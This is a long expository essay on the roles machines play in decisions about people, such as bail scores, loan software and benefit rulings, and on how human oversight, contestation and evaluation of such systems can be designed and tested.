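# Assigning roles to machines in high-stakes decisions and keeping human authority over them

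## What roles a machine can have in a decision

Courts, hospitals, banks, benefit offices and armies now use machines in decisions about people. A judge setting bail may have a risk score in the file, a hospital may run a program over its scans, and an employer may use software to sort job applications. The machine can be anything from a scoring sheet that a clerk adds up to a large language model that processes the whole case file. Its role is the part in the decision that someone assigns to it in advance. It may advise a person, supply a separate second opinion, control which cases a person sees, or decide alone.

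### Predictions and decisions

Most of these machines make predictions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, is a scoring tool that American courts use for people awaiting trial. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the initiative that promotes the tool, lists the nine facts it uses, including age at arrest, pending charges and past failures to appear. The tool assigns points for each fact and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for arrest for a violent crime.

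A defendant's estimated chance of missing a hearing is not enough to decide whether to jail them. A 30 percent chance might justify a text-message reminder, a monthly check-in or jail, depending on how bad a missed hearing is and how bad it is to jail someone who would have turned up.

People therefore have to write a rule that leads from score to outcome. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks each jurisdiction to draw up its own grid, matching pairs of scores to levels of release. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes one such grid, under which the court got a recommendation of release on a signature, with no cash, if both scores were below 5 and no special rule applied. Another county could use the same predictions but draw the line at 4. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) points out that even a system that acts on a score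 automatically contains a decision rule, usually a cut-off.

Some decisions also require knowing what effect an action would have, which a forecast alone doesn't show. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, compares a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when it's cloudy with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The first person needs only the chance of rain, but the policymaker has to know whether dancing brings rain. Bail decisions involve both kinds of question. A score gives the chance that a person will miss court, but not what would change that chance. A court needs separate research for that, such as the finding cited by APPR that reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

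### Errors and thresholds

Suppose 1,000 people are awaiting trial and 100 of them would miss court if released. A tool flags 250 people as high risk, of whom 70 would miss court and 180 would attend. The 180 are false positives. The 30 people who would miss court but were not flagged are false negatives. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the tool catches, is 70 percent. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it clears, is 720 out of 900, or 80 percent. Even with these rates, only 28 percent of the flagged people would miss court, because people who would attend outnumber those who would not by nine to one.

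The threshold is the score at which the flag switches on. With a lower threshold, the tool might catch 90 of the 100 but also flag 450 of the 900, so sensitivity rises to 90 percent and specificity falls to 50 percent. The 20 extra catches come with 270 extra false alarms, or 13.5 per extra catch. That is probably a good trade if the flag leads to a text message, but if it leads to jail, one would have to believe that one missed hearing is worse than thirteen needless detentions.

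*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) both derive the threshold for acting from the value of the four possible outcomes. In the simplest version, correct decisions do no harm, a false positive does harm *a* and a false negative does harm *b*. Acting on a case with probability *p* then makes sense when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, when *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 10 percent if a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive.

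The formula is only as good as the harms that people assign to each outcome. *Fairness in machine learning* raises the possibility that detaining someone before trial violates their rights even when the prediction was right. If it does, the formula can't assume that correct decisions do no harm. Courts also can't count the false positives among the people they jail, because those people can't miss a hearing.

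### Four roles

The same score, with the same threshold, can enter a decision in quite different ways.

| Role | Everyday case | Who sees the case | Who acts last | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A judge gets a risk score before setting bail | The judge, with the score in view | The judge | The judge's decision stands; it is an override |
| Independent second opinion | A radiologist and a program each assess the same mammogram | Both, separately | A person, after comparing the two results | A rule set in advance sends the scan for another look |
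| Gatekeeper | Software picks which payments a bank's staff check for money laundering | The software processes all payments; staff see only the ones it passes on | Staff on those payments, the software on the rest | Staff can clear a flagged payment but cannot dispute one they never saw |
| Final decision-maker | Software approves or refuses a loan | The software; a person only at an audit or appeal | The software | The outcome stands unless an audit or appeal reverses it |

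An adviser and an independent second opinion differ only in the order of events, so the same program reading the same scan can be either. If the radiologist looks at the program's marks before making up her mind, the program is an adviser, and her judgment is no longer a separate check on the marks. A gatekeeper may also determine how many people look at a case, for instance one radiologist or two. A single system can hold more than one role. Loan software that approves the clear applications and passes the doubtful ones to a loan officer (engineers call this deferral) is the final decision-maker for the first group and a gatekeeper for the second.

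Having a person deliver the decision doesn't change the machine's role either. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use such systems in healthcare, finance and management. In the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. One banker said of refusals that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it."

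Policy documents more often describe the human's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Other documents use the words differently. In *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of the first edition of that country's framework, a human over the loop can adjust the system's parameters and keeps partial control. The second edition, from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC, 2020), describes this role as supervisory, which is close to what the 2026 text calls "on the loop". Datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide with definitions inspired by the EU's, also includes intervention during the system's design in "on the loop".

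In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to clarify the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" by looking at the human's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them. A human is on the loop if the process runs without them but they can prevent, change or override its result. This is an improvement, but "on the loop" still covers a wide range of arrangements. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the term to tutors who periodically review logs of students' chats with an AI system, after the students have received their answers.

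Even the tidier definition doesn't separate the four roles. The radiologist is in the loop whether the program advises her or gives a separate opinion. A recruiter who approves every hire from a machine-made shortlist is in the loop for the people on it but not for the other applicants. Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, used the "over the loop" label for an anti-money-laundering model that was allowed to classify transactions. A reader can't tell from the label which transactions a person looked at. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes its title from this habit of offering "a human in the loop" as reassurance without examining what the human's oversight consists of.

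### Relying too much and too little

Whatever the machine's role, people can follow it when it is wrong, which is overreliance, or reject it when it is right, which is underreliance. Researchers call habitual overreliance automation bias and habitual underreliance algorithm aversion. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both overreliance and underreliance. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

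Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the two failures misuse and disuse, and traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, and the people who work with it learn to ignore it. False alarms arise easily, as in the bail example, where a tool with 80 percent specificity was still wrong about 180 of the 250 people it flagged.

An override alone is not a sign of either failure. A judge may depart from a recommendation because she thinks the prediction is wrong for this defendant, or she may accept the prediction but set a different threshold because she considers jail a more serious harm than the committee that drew up the grid did. Outcomes over many cases can show whether she predicts better than the tool, but not whether her threshold is mistaken, since that is a disagreement about values. Field studies can examine how often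 people follow advice and when they are right to.

### Meehl, Sheridan and Verplank, Bainbridge

Researchers were comparing human predictions with formulas before computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, one point each, and compared his predictions for 1,000 men with those of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method had to classify everyone. When they predicted that a man would keep parole, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and Burgess was right 86 percent of the time. When they predicted that a man would break it, the psychiatrists were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, and Burgess was right 51 percent of the time.

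The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and other comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked only whether a statistical rule or an expert predicts better when both have the same fixed data and there is a small set of possible outcomes. He concluded that the rule is never worse and is often better. Later evidence has mostly supported this conclusion. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a review from 2000 of 136 comparisons, in which the formula was clearly better than the experts in 46 percent, close to them in 48 percent, and clearly worse in under 6 percent.

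Recht thinks the scoring method nearly settles the contest between experts and statistics. Suppose that in a group of people with identical data, a share *q* have the outcome. A forecaster who gives them all the probability *p* and is scored by squared error has an average penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which is what statistical methods estimate. Experts object that they notice exceptions. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl granted that a person would notice the broken leg and that a statistical table would not include it. But he replied that one should then count how often experts are right when they claim to have found such an exception.

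That reply is sound, and it gives an organisation a way to measure overrides. But Meehl's result doesn't cover facts missing from the data or decisions with open-ended answers, and he never proposed doing without clinicians. Recht adds that rules become outdated as populations change, and that an average gives little information about how a decision affects a particular person.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles. It introduced the ten "levels of automation" that engineers still use. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the human approves, and acts unless the human vetoes in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. The scale orders advice and autonomous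 action well enough, but it has no obvious level for a second opinion, which is separate from advice and no more or less automated.

A high level of automation leaves people with the job of watching. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, explains why they do it badly. Even a motivated person can keep watching a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has to take over in an emergency is out of practice just when the task is hardest. The operator also has to check a computer that is there because it does the job better. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. A judge with an afternoon to read a file is better placed than an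 operator with seconds to act, but a reviewer's position becomes more like the operator's the closer the work comes to approving hundreds of nearly always correct outputs a day.

### The role on paper and the role in practice

For most of this history, a machine's design largely determined its role. The PSA produces scores from nine facts and can't read the rest of the file. A general-purpose model can write a recommendation, assess the same file separately, sort the queue or issue the decision, and an organisation can switch it between these roles by changing its instructions and permissions. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's information systems research centre, describes One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents in operation. Some resolve customers' questions without staff. One recommends how to manage the network's power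 use, and people make the decision. Marketing staff review the customer lists that another agent builds but may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows, so its role could change without anyone explicitly deciding to reassign it.

A machine's role can also differ from its description from the start. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both sign the final decision, but software has already filtered the options and put one of them first. Bader cites figures on how many firms use AI, but none on how often software settles a choice in this way. Lee and colleagues interviewed a recruiting director who said of his formally advisory system, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." People at his firm had to explain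 themselves to the team when they disagreed with the system, but not when they agreed. Lee and colleagues use this to distinguish an assistant from what they call a manager. Professionals override an assistant as an ordinary part of their work, but they have to justify overriding a manager.

By that test, the PSA is somewhere in between. APPR states that the tool does not replace judicial discretion, but the local grid sets a presumed level of release for each pair of scores, and APPR advises jurisdictions to limit the kinds of case that may depart from it. That advice is reasonable, because a grid with many exceptions would not make decisions consistent. Still, the presumption leaves a judge who agrees with the grid with less to do than one who disagrees.

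A machine's real role can also be weaker than its official one. At one multinational chain, scheduling software officially ran the shift, but a crew member told Lee and colleagues that staff followed it for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing what they wanted.

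## Whether a machine should take part in the decision at all

An organisation has to decide whether a machine should take part in a decision before it chooses the machine's role. Part of the argument is about whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, which evidence can settle. The rest is about whether people are entitled to have a person decide their case even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

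### Noise, bias and correction

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for delegating decisions to algorithms because they remove noise and may reduce bias (*Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias*, Duke Law Journal, 2022). Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, as when two judges would give the same defendant different sentences. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. Mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the judgments. Suppose the right sentence is four years and three judges would give two, four and six. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7. A rule that always gives five years has a bias of one year but a squared error of only 1. A rule that always gives six years has a squared error of 4, which is worse than the judges'.

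A fixed rule removes noise because it returns the same output for the same input. It only "potentially" removes bias because people have to build it well, and a rule derived from biased decisions repeats the bias in every case. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same file on different runs, so an agency that uses one has to measure its noise.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already relies on algorithms. Brains process information through neural networks, and legislatures, courts and agencies follow procedures that turn many people's views into one decision. They think these human algorithms are arguably more complex than digital ones and more open to abuse. A critic who calls software inscrutable therefore has to explain why a committee is less so. Coglianese and Lai recommend that officials decide case by case whether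 a task suits machine learning and whether the software would demonstrably improve on the current process.

Software is also easier to correct, at least for whoever has access to it. An agency can run thousands of test cases through a scoring rule, find that it treats one group badly and change it for every office at once, but the agency can't test or correct five hundred caseworkers that way.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that even if people decide badly, it doesn't follow that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not equipped to handle. That seems right about some decisions but irrelevant to others, such as where to dig for defective water pipes, which doesn't involve judging a person. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a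 machine-learning tool that was very good at locating these pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer, and residents lost a good deal by the change.

### Judging a person's own case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only a person can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can't do this, because it works by generalising from earlier cases. For example, a claimant might lose a benefit for missing an appointment while she sat with her dying father. The agency could add a field for family deaths, but that only makes the categories narrower, and someone else will miss an appointment for a reason that has no field. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a related objection to predictive algorithms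 in court, which is that they draw their authority from facts about populations, while the law is committed to evaluating the individual carefully.

Binns claims that a person has to make any decision that calls for individual justice, but in many decisions consistency matters more. Two claimants in the same position should get the same treatment, and an official who is free to consider everything about each of them may be harsher with one. For a flat-rate payment with clear conditions, most people would probably choose consistency over individual justice.

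In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people and machines differ this sharply. He points out that people generalise too, and that an agency can give a machine facts about the individual. He does grant one difference, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, has good statistical grounds for believing that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had been showing one. Either kind can support a prediction. But if the state punishes someone on evidence like the owner's, the punishment doesn't depend on what that person did, so it can't deter anyone.

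Huq then sets the point aside too quickly, arguing that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. If the evidence against a woman would have been the same whatever she did, she could not have avoided the penalty by behaving well, so she has as much reason to complain as the state. Huq is more convincing when he says that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, not to establish what someone did. The demand for individual judgment is therefore strongest when a decision assigns blame for a past act, and weaker when a decision depends on predicting who will need a reminder.

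### Predicting people in order to decide about them

A forecast can be a poor basis for a decision even when nobody is assigning blame. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on that prediction. The category includes tools that forecast who will reoffend, drop out of college or do well in a job, but not tools that detect cancer already present in a scan.

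Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues set out to show that they don't meet those standards. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and checked whether seven criticisms applied to eight of the systems they found. Several of the criticisms concern the prediction itself. A prediction doesn't show which action would help, as in the rain dance example. Developers predict what their records contain, such as arrests, instead of what they care about, such as crime. The people a tool is used on differ from the people in its training data. And much of what happens in people's lives is hard to predict from any data.

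Three criticisms remain. A tool may work less well for some groups, in ways that technical adjustments don't fix. Applicants learn what raises the score and do that instead of what the score was supposed to measure. Finally, a fair procedure has to let people contest the result, which takes staff and time and uses up some of the promised savings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which shares all four of the earlier paper's authors, takes the first of these criticisms further. It treats installing a predictive system as a change of policy, to be judged by its effects on people.

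Judges and managers also predict, from the same records and with the same ignorance of what would help, so this flaw is no reason to prefer them to a machine. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that using machine forecasts instead of judges' decisions could halve the rate of repeat offending among released defendants, from 20 percent to 10. But a judge can ask a defendant why he missed court last time, and if a tool is designed to predict the wrong thing, it affects every court that uses it. An organisation can also choose not to predict at all. For example, a court can send a reminder to every defendant instead of working out who is likely to forget.

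Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer explains how it avoids the flaws. Their companion article, *AI cannot predict the future*, provides a rubric of 27 questions for checking this. Coglianese and Lai also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the machine, but the two groups differ over what would meet it. A bail tool might predict rearrest better than judges do, which would count as a demonstrable improvement for Coglianese and Lai, and still fail Wang and colleagues' test because rearrest was the wrong thing to predict.

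### Whether a right to a human decision is the remedy

One option is to let people insist on a human decision, and European data protection law gives them a qualified right to do so. Huq thinks that for this right to mean anything, it must be a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone, since people are already involved in designing every system. He finds no justification for such a right that works.

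He argues that accuracy doesn't justify a right to a human decision, because machines usually make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. He thinks dignity doesn't justify one either. An overworked official who judges a claimant in a few minutes can be more humiliating than a form, and some people would rather not have a powerful stranger examine their failings. He also rejects the demand for reasons as a justification, since governments often act without giving any, and a machine's designers have at least settled their reasons in advance. Finally, he doubts that scattered individuals could do much about the state's growing power by invoking a right one case at a time.

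Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the article in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees, and adds that customers who use eBay's automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. The comparison is weak because a buyer who dislikes eBay can shop elsewhere, but someone applying for housing assistance can't. Huq is more careful. He concedes in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the view that a state's authority over its citizens depends on their taking part in decisions about them, though he doesn't find that view compelling.

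His most practical argument is that human review can add more errors than it removes. In a made-up example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers check all of them, correct 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overturn 4 percent of the correct decisions. They fix 300 errors and create 380, so the total rises from 500 to 580. Because the machine makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, even a small rate of mistaken overrides creates many new errors.

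Huq's evidence that this happens comes from studies of probation officers, whose overrides made risk predictions less accurate, and from federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a simple algorithm, into advice. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, and one study found that they had doubled. The sentencing example supports less than he wants it to, because it shows that judges became less consistent but not that their sentences became worse. The guidelines may have been too harsh to begin with.

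The argument has a larger gap. Probation officers and judges could depart from the tool or the guidelines in any case they liked, whereas people invoke a right to a human decision when they think the machine got it wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask for review in the example above, and 300 of them are right to complain. Reviewers with the same skill as before would fix 180 errors and create 28. Huq calls individuals too erratic to serve as a safeguard, and those with the least time and confidence may well appeal least. But the people who do appeal will often have information that the system lacks.

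Huq's own leading example is a case of this kind. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only because one official took the trouble to check. Huq replies that every system makes some errors and that people are owed a better machine. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", with sound training data and regular audits. Audits would help later applicants, but they would not have got Taylor her housing assistance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge a decision in addition to such general controls, and the combination fits her case better than either remedy alone.

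Shany (2023) instead assesses the proposed right by looking at how people have justified new human rights in the past. His criteria are moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By those criteria, the public's wish for human review, which Huq describes as "little more than an aesthetic preference", gives the right some support even without a philosophical proof.

Huq also limits his case. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component, which in his view include much of what courts do.

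### Meaningful human control

A person may make the final decision and still not control the outcome. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a term for the difference. The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The phrase spread from UN weapons talks to cars, medicine and courts without an agreed definition.

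The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Liu and Xu explain that the theory builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

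The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. If software keeps withholding a sick man's benefit after he has sent in a medical certificate, the system fails to track a reason that plainly matters. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. If a caseworker signs the order without knowing what the score means, and the engineer who does know has never considered what happens to a family without income, neither of them satisfies the condition.

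This theory's two conditions differ from the usual distinction between humans in and on the loop. A system could satisfy both conditions while acting alone, or fail both even though an official approves every output. The theory is a useful correction, but it gives little help when people disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, as they nearly always do in sentencing.

### What machines shouldn't do

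The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that theories of control start too late. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that we must first ask whether a machine should produce a given output at all, and that machines should not produce evaluative outputs. One practical reason he gives is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, because there is no correct answer to compare its output with. He also holds that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and that they should not be in a position to change people's values. Finally, people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and he thinks current AI can't supply them.

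In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) similarly distinguishes outputs that someone can verify from outputs that nobody can. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can prove the classification wrong. If it classifies an applicant as a good candidate, hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what "good" means. Even excellent work by the person hired wouldn't prove the classification right, since someone better may have applied. The table applies his criterion to these and some other outputs.

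| Output | How someone could check it | Under Robbins's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| This mole is cancerous | Biopsy | Allowed |
| This defendant will miss court | Release the defendant and wait | Allowed |
| This claimant hid income | Investigate | Allowed as a finding of fact |
| This applicant is a good candidate | No agreed check | Ruled out |
| This defendant deserves four years | No agreed check | Ruled out |

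The third row is a problem for Robbins. In 2021 he told Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology, that machines must not take decisions that require an explanation, and he gave an accusation of fraud as one example. In his thesis of the same year, he suggested that the outputs which require explanation are evaluations with serious moral consequences. But whether a claimant hid income is a question of fact, and she is still owed an explanation. A ban on evaluative outputs therefore misses some decisions that the demand for explanations was meant to cover, so anyone who adopts the criterion needs a separate rule about giving reasons.

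Robbins's line is also easy to get round. Instead of a "good candidate" score, a vendor can sell a forecast of whether the applicant will still be employed in two years with a rating of four out of five. That forecast can be verified, but the evaluation has moved into the choice of target and the managers' ratings. Similarly, the rule "Release if both scores are below 5" produces a recommendation about what ought to happen, although people made the value judgment when they drew up the grid. Robbins's line makes sense here only if it separates making an evaluation from applying one that people have already made and can explain.

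His last reason is harder to defend with language models, because they can write out considerations for any conclusion. Robbins doubts that anyone can confirm that an explanation is faithful when one model is used to explain another, and he compares such methods to a translation from a language that nobody can read. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that giving a reason is an action that requires moral agency, so a machine's output isn't yet a reason. On this view, a person could still read the text, agree with it and take responsibility for it.

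Whether a person really evaluates the case depends on their working conditions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software that drafts rulings on contested unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee reviews each draft and signs or revises it, and the aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee revises the draft, the agency investigates the discrepancy. The referee formally evaluates the claim, but she can't read much of a transcript in five minutes, and disagreeing with the draft makes work for her colleagues.

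Robbins's line works well enough as a test for a single output, and Huq, who starts from the opposite side, would exclude machines from much the same decisions. But most consequential decisions have both factual and evaluative parts, so the test can't sort whole systems into good and bad. It makes sense to separate a decision into those parts before applying it.

### Five questions to answer in writing

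The dispute raises questions that have definite answers in a particular case. Before choosing a product, it is worth writing down the answers separately for each output, along with the name of the person responsible for them. That person could then be the one the tracing condition requires.

1. **Is there a right answer that someone can check?** Name the check, who will carry it out and which cases it will miss. A biopsy reveals false alarms, but doctors rarely cut out a mole that the software has cleared.
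2. **Is the error reversible?** Say how long it takes to put right and what the person has lost by then. An agency can repay a benefit, but the claimant may already have lost the flat.
3. **Can the person contest it?** They need to know that there was a decision, what it relied on and how to reach someone who can change it. Consider also who would complain about a mistake in the person's favour.
4. **Is the target a fair stand-in for the goal?** Write both down next to each other, for instance "arrested within two years" and "dangerous to the public".
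5. **What happens without the machine?** Describe the real alternative, including its delays and inconsistencies, and any remedy that needs no prediction.

The answers have different consequences and shouldn't be combined into a score. If an output has no checkable answer, people should make that judgment themselves, however good the other answers are. If an error is irreversible or nobody will contest it, someone has to catch it before it takes effect. If the target is poor, it needs to be replaced or the machine left out, because adding a reviewer won't fix it. Even *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), which matches the amount of human oversight to the level of risk, quotes Green's objection that people can't perform the oversight that policies require. The last answer can be a reason to use a mediocre machine if the alternative is a two-year queue, or to reject a good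 one if a text message would do.

When a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years asks for another three months' supply, most of what a doctor has to establish is checkable: whether the drug and dose are unchanged, whether recent blood tests are in range, and whether a new medicine interacts with this one. Most errors are also reversible. If software handles the request and wrongly refuses it, the patient can ring the surgery. Wrong approvals are harder to catch, because a patient who gets her tablets has no reason to complain. Lisinopril, a common drug of this kind, can harm a fetus, and a woman who has become pregnant since her last visit may not know that she should stop taking it. The software therefore has to ask whether she is pregnant before it renews the prescription, and pass her to a doctor if the answer is yes or unclear.

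Developers also need to choose the target carefully, because scoring the software by how often it agrees with doctors rewards it for copying those who renew out of habit. Agreement is a fair measure only if the doctors reviewed each file properly. Without the machine, a patient may run out of tablets while waiting for a busy doctor to look briefly at the request and approve it. Given these answers, there is a good case for letting software renew a list of low-risk medicines, as Utah has allowed in a pilot, and for excluding any drug that is addictive or for which a small dosing error is dangerous.

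Sentencing has to be separated into its parts before the questions can be answered. A forecast that a defendant will be arrested again can be checked, but only for people who are free to be arrested. No later event will show that a four-year sentence was correct, because the sentence depends on how much weight the court gives to desert, deterrence, public safety and mercy. An appeal court can shorten a sentence but can't give back the months already served. The defendant can contest the sentence, but contesting a risk score is hard if its maker keeps the method secret.

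That was part of the complaint in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court let judges see a risk score but held that it must not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the ruling as an attempt to fit a bureaucratic tool to a moral judgment. The tool fits even less well because it predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Even a perfect measure of future crime would not show what a person deserves for a past one.

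The case for a machine is strongest on the fifth question. Judges differ, and according to one study Huq cites, a defendant assigned to a harsh judge may get a sentence six months longer. That is a serious injustice, but a risk score is an odd remedy. A court could instead use software to show the judge what sentences others have imposed in similar cases, which are facts that both sides can check and dispute. The comparison would carry over any bias in those sentences, and somebody would have to decide which cases count as similar. But it would at least address inconsistency between judges without predicting anything about the defendant, and the judge would still have to choose the sentence and give reasons for it.

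## Testing people, machines and combinations before choosing a role

An agency that has answered those questions and still wants a machine has to find out how well its staff decide now, how well the machine would decide alone, and how well the two would do in the planned arrangement. A vendor's accuracy figure measures only how well the machine decides alone.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, divides the research on courts in much the same way, asking whether risk tools predict well, whether they predict better than people, and whether they change what judges do. A favorable result on one question doesn't imply a favorable result on the others. Dyevre finds that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

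### Setting up a fair comparison

Staff, software and the two combined need to be tested on the same cases, or on similar groups of cases created by random assignment. If staff get the difficult files and software gets the easy ones, the software will look better than it is. Staff should have everything they normally use, including interviews and phone calls. The combined test should use the same screen, time per case and rule for handling disagreements as the real work, because a reviewer who does well with ten minutes per file may do poorly with two.

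The agency should also set the threshold and the weight of each type of error before it looks at the results, because someone who has seen them may be able to choose weights that favour either staff or the machine. Suppose staff make 80 false positives and 20 false negatives in 1,000 cases, while the machine makes 50 and 40. The machine makes fewer errors, 90 against 100. But if a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the weighted total is 140 for staff and 170 for the machine.

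In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, the researcher Michelle Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. She observes that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

We can score a decision only if we know what the right answer was, and the decision often prevents us from finding out. A bank must make a loan to find out whether the borrower will repay it, a court must release a defendant to find out whether he will turn up, and an employer never sees the work of the people it rejected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering it as a graduate student while advising a microlending company that wanted to use machine learning in its loan decisions.

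At a hypothetical bank, loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank tests software on the same files and finds that it would also have approved 600 applicants, including 100 whom the officers refused. Of the 500 approved by both, 20 defaulted, so the software would have avoided the other 40 defaults. But nobody knows how many of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted. If 10 had, the software's total would be 30 defaults, half the officers' total. If 70 had, it would be 90.

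The repayment records of approved applicants who look the same on paper may not be a reliable way to fill the gap. The officers refused these 100 people, perhaps because of something they noticed in the interview and never wrote down, and the approved applicants may differ in that respect.

Old records can show what happens when a machine is stricter than people, but not when it is more lenient, because they include outcomes only for the cases people approved. An agency that wants software in order to refuse or detain fewer people therefore has the least evidence. A bank can get some by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and treating the defaults as a research cost, but a court can't easily release defendants at random.

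### Using the records of lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around this in New York City's bail courts. Judges there have similar caseloads because defendants are assigned to them largely by chance, but some judges release more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, and 14 miss court. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and has the algorithm jail the 10 it ranks as riskiest. If 7 of those 10 missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did too, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researcher doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the algorithm only removes people whose outcomes are known. This also means the method can't test a policy more lenient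 than that of the most lenient judges.

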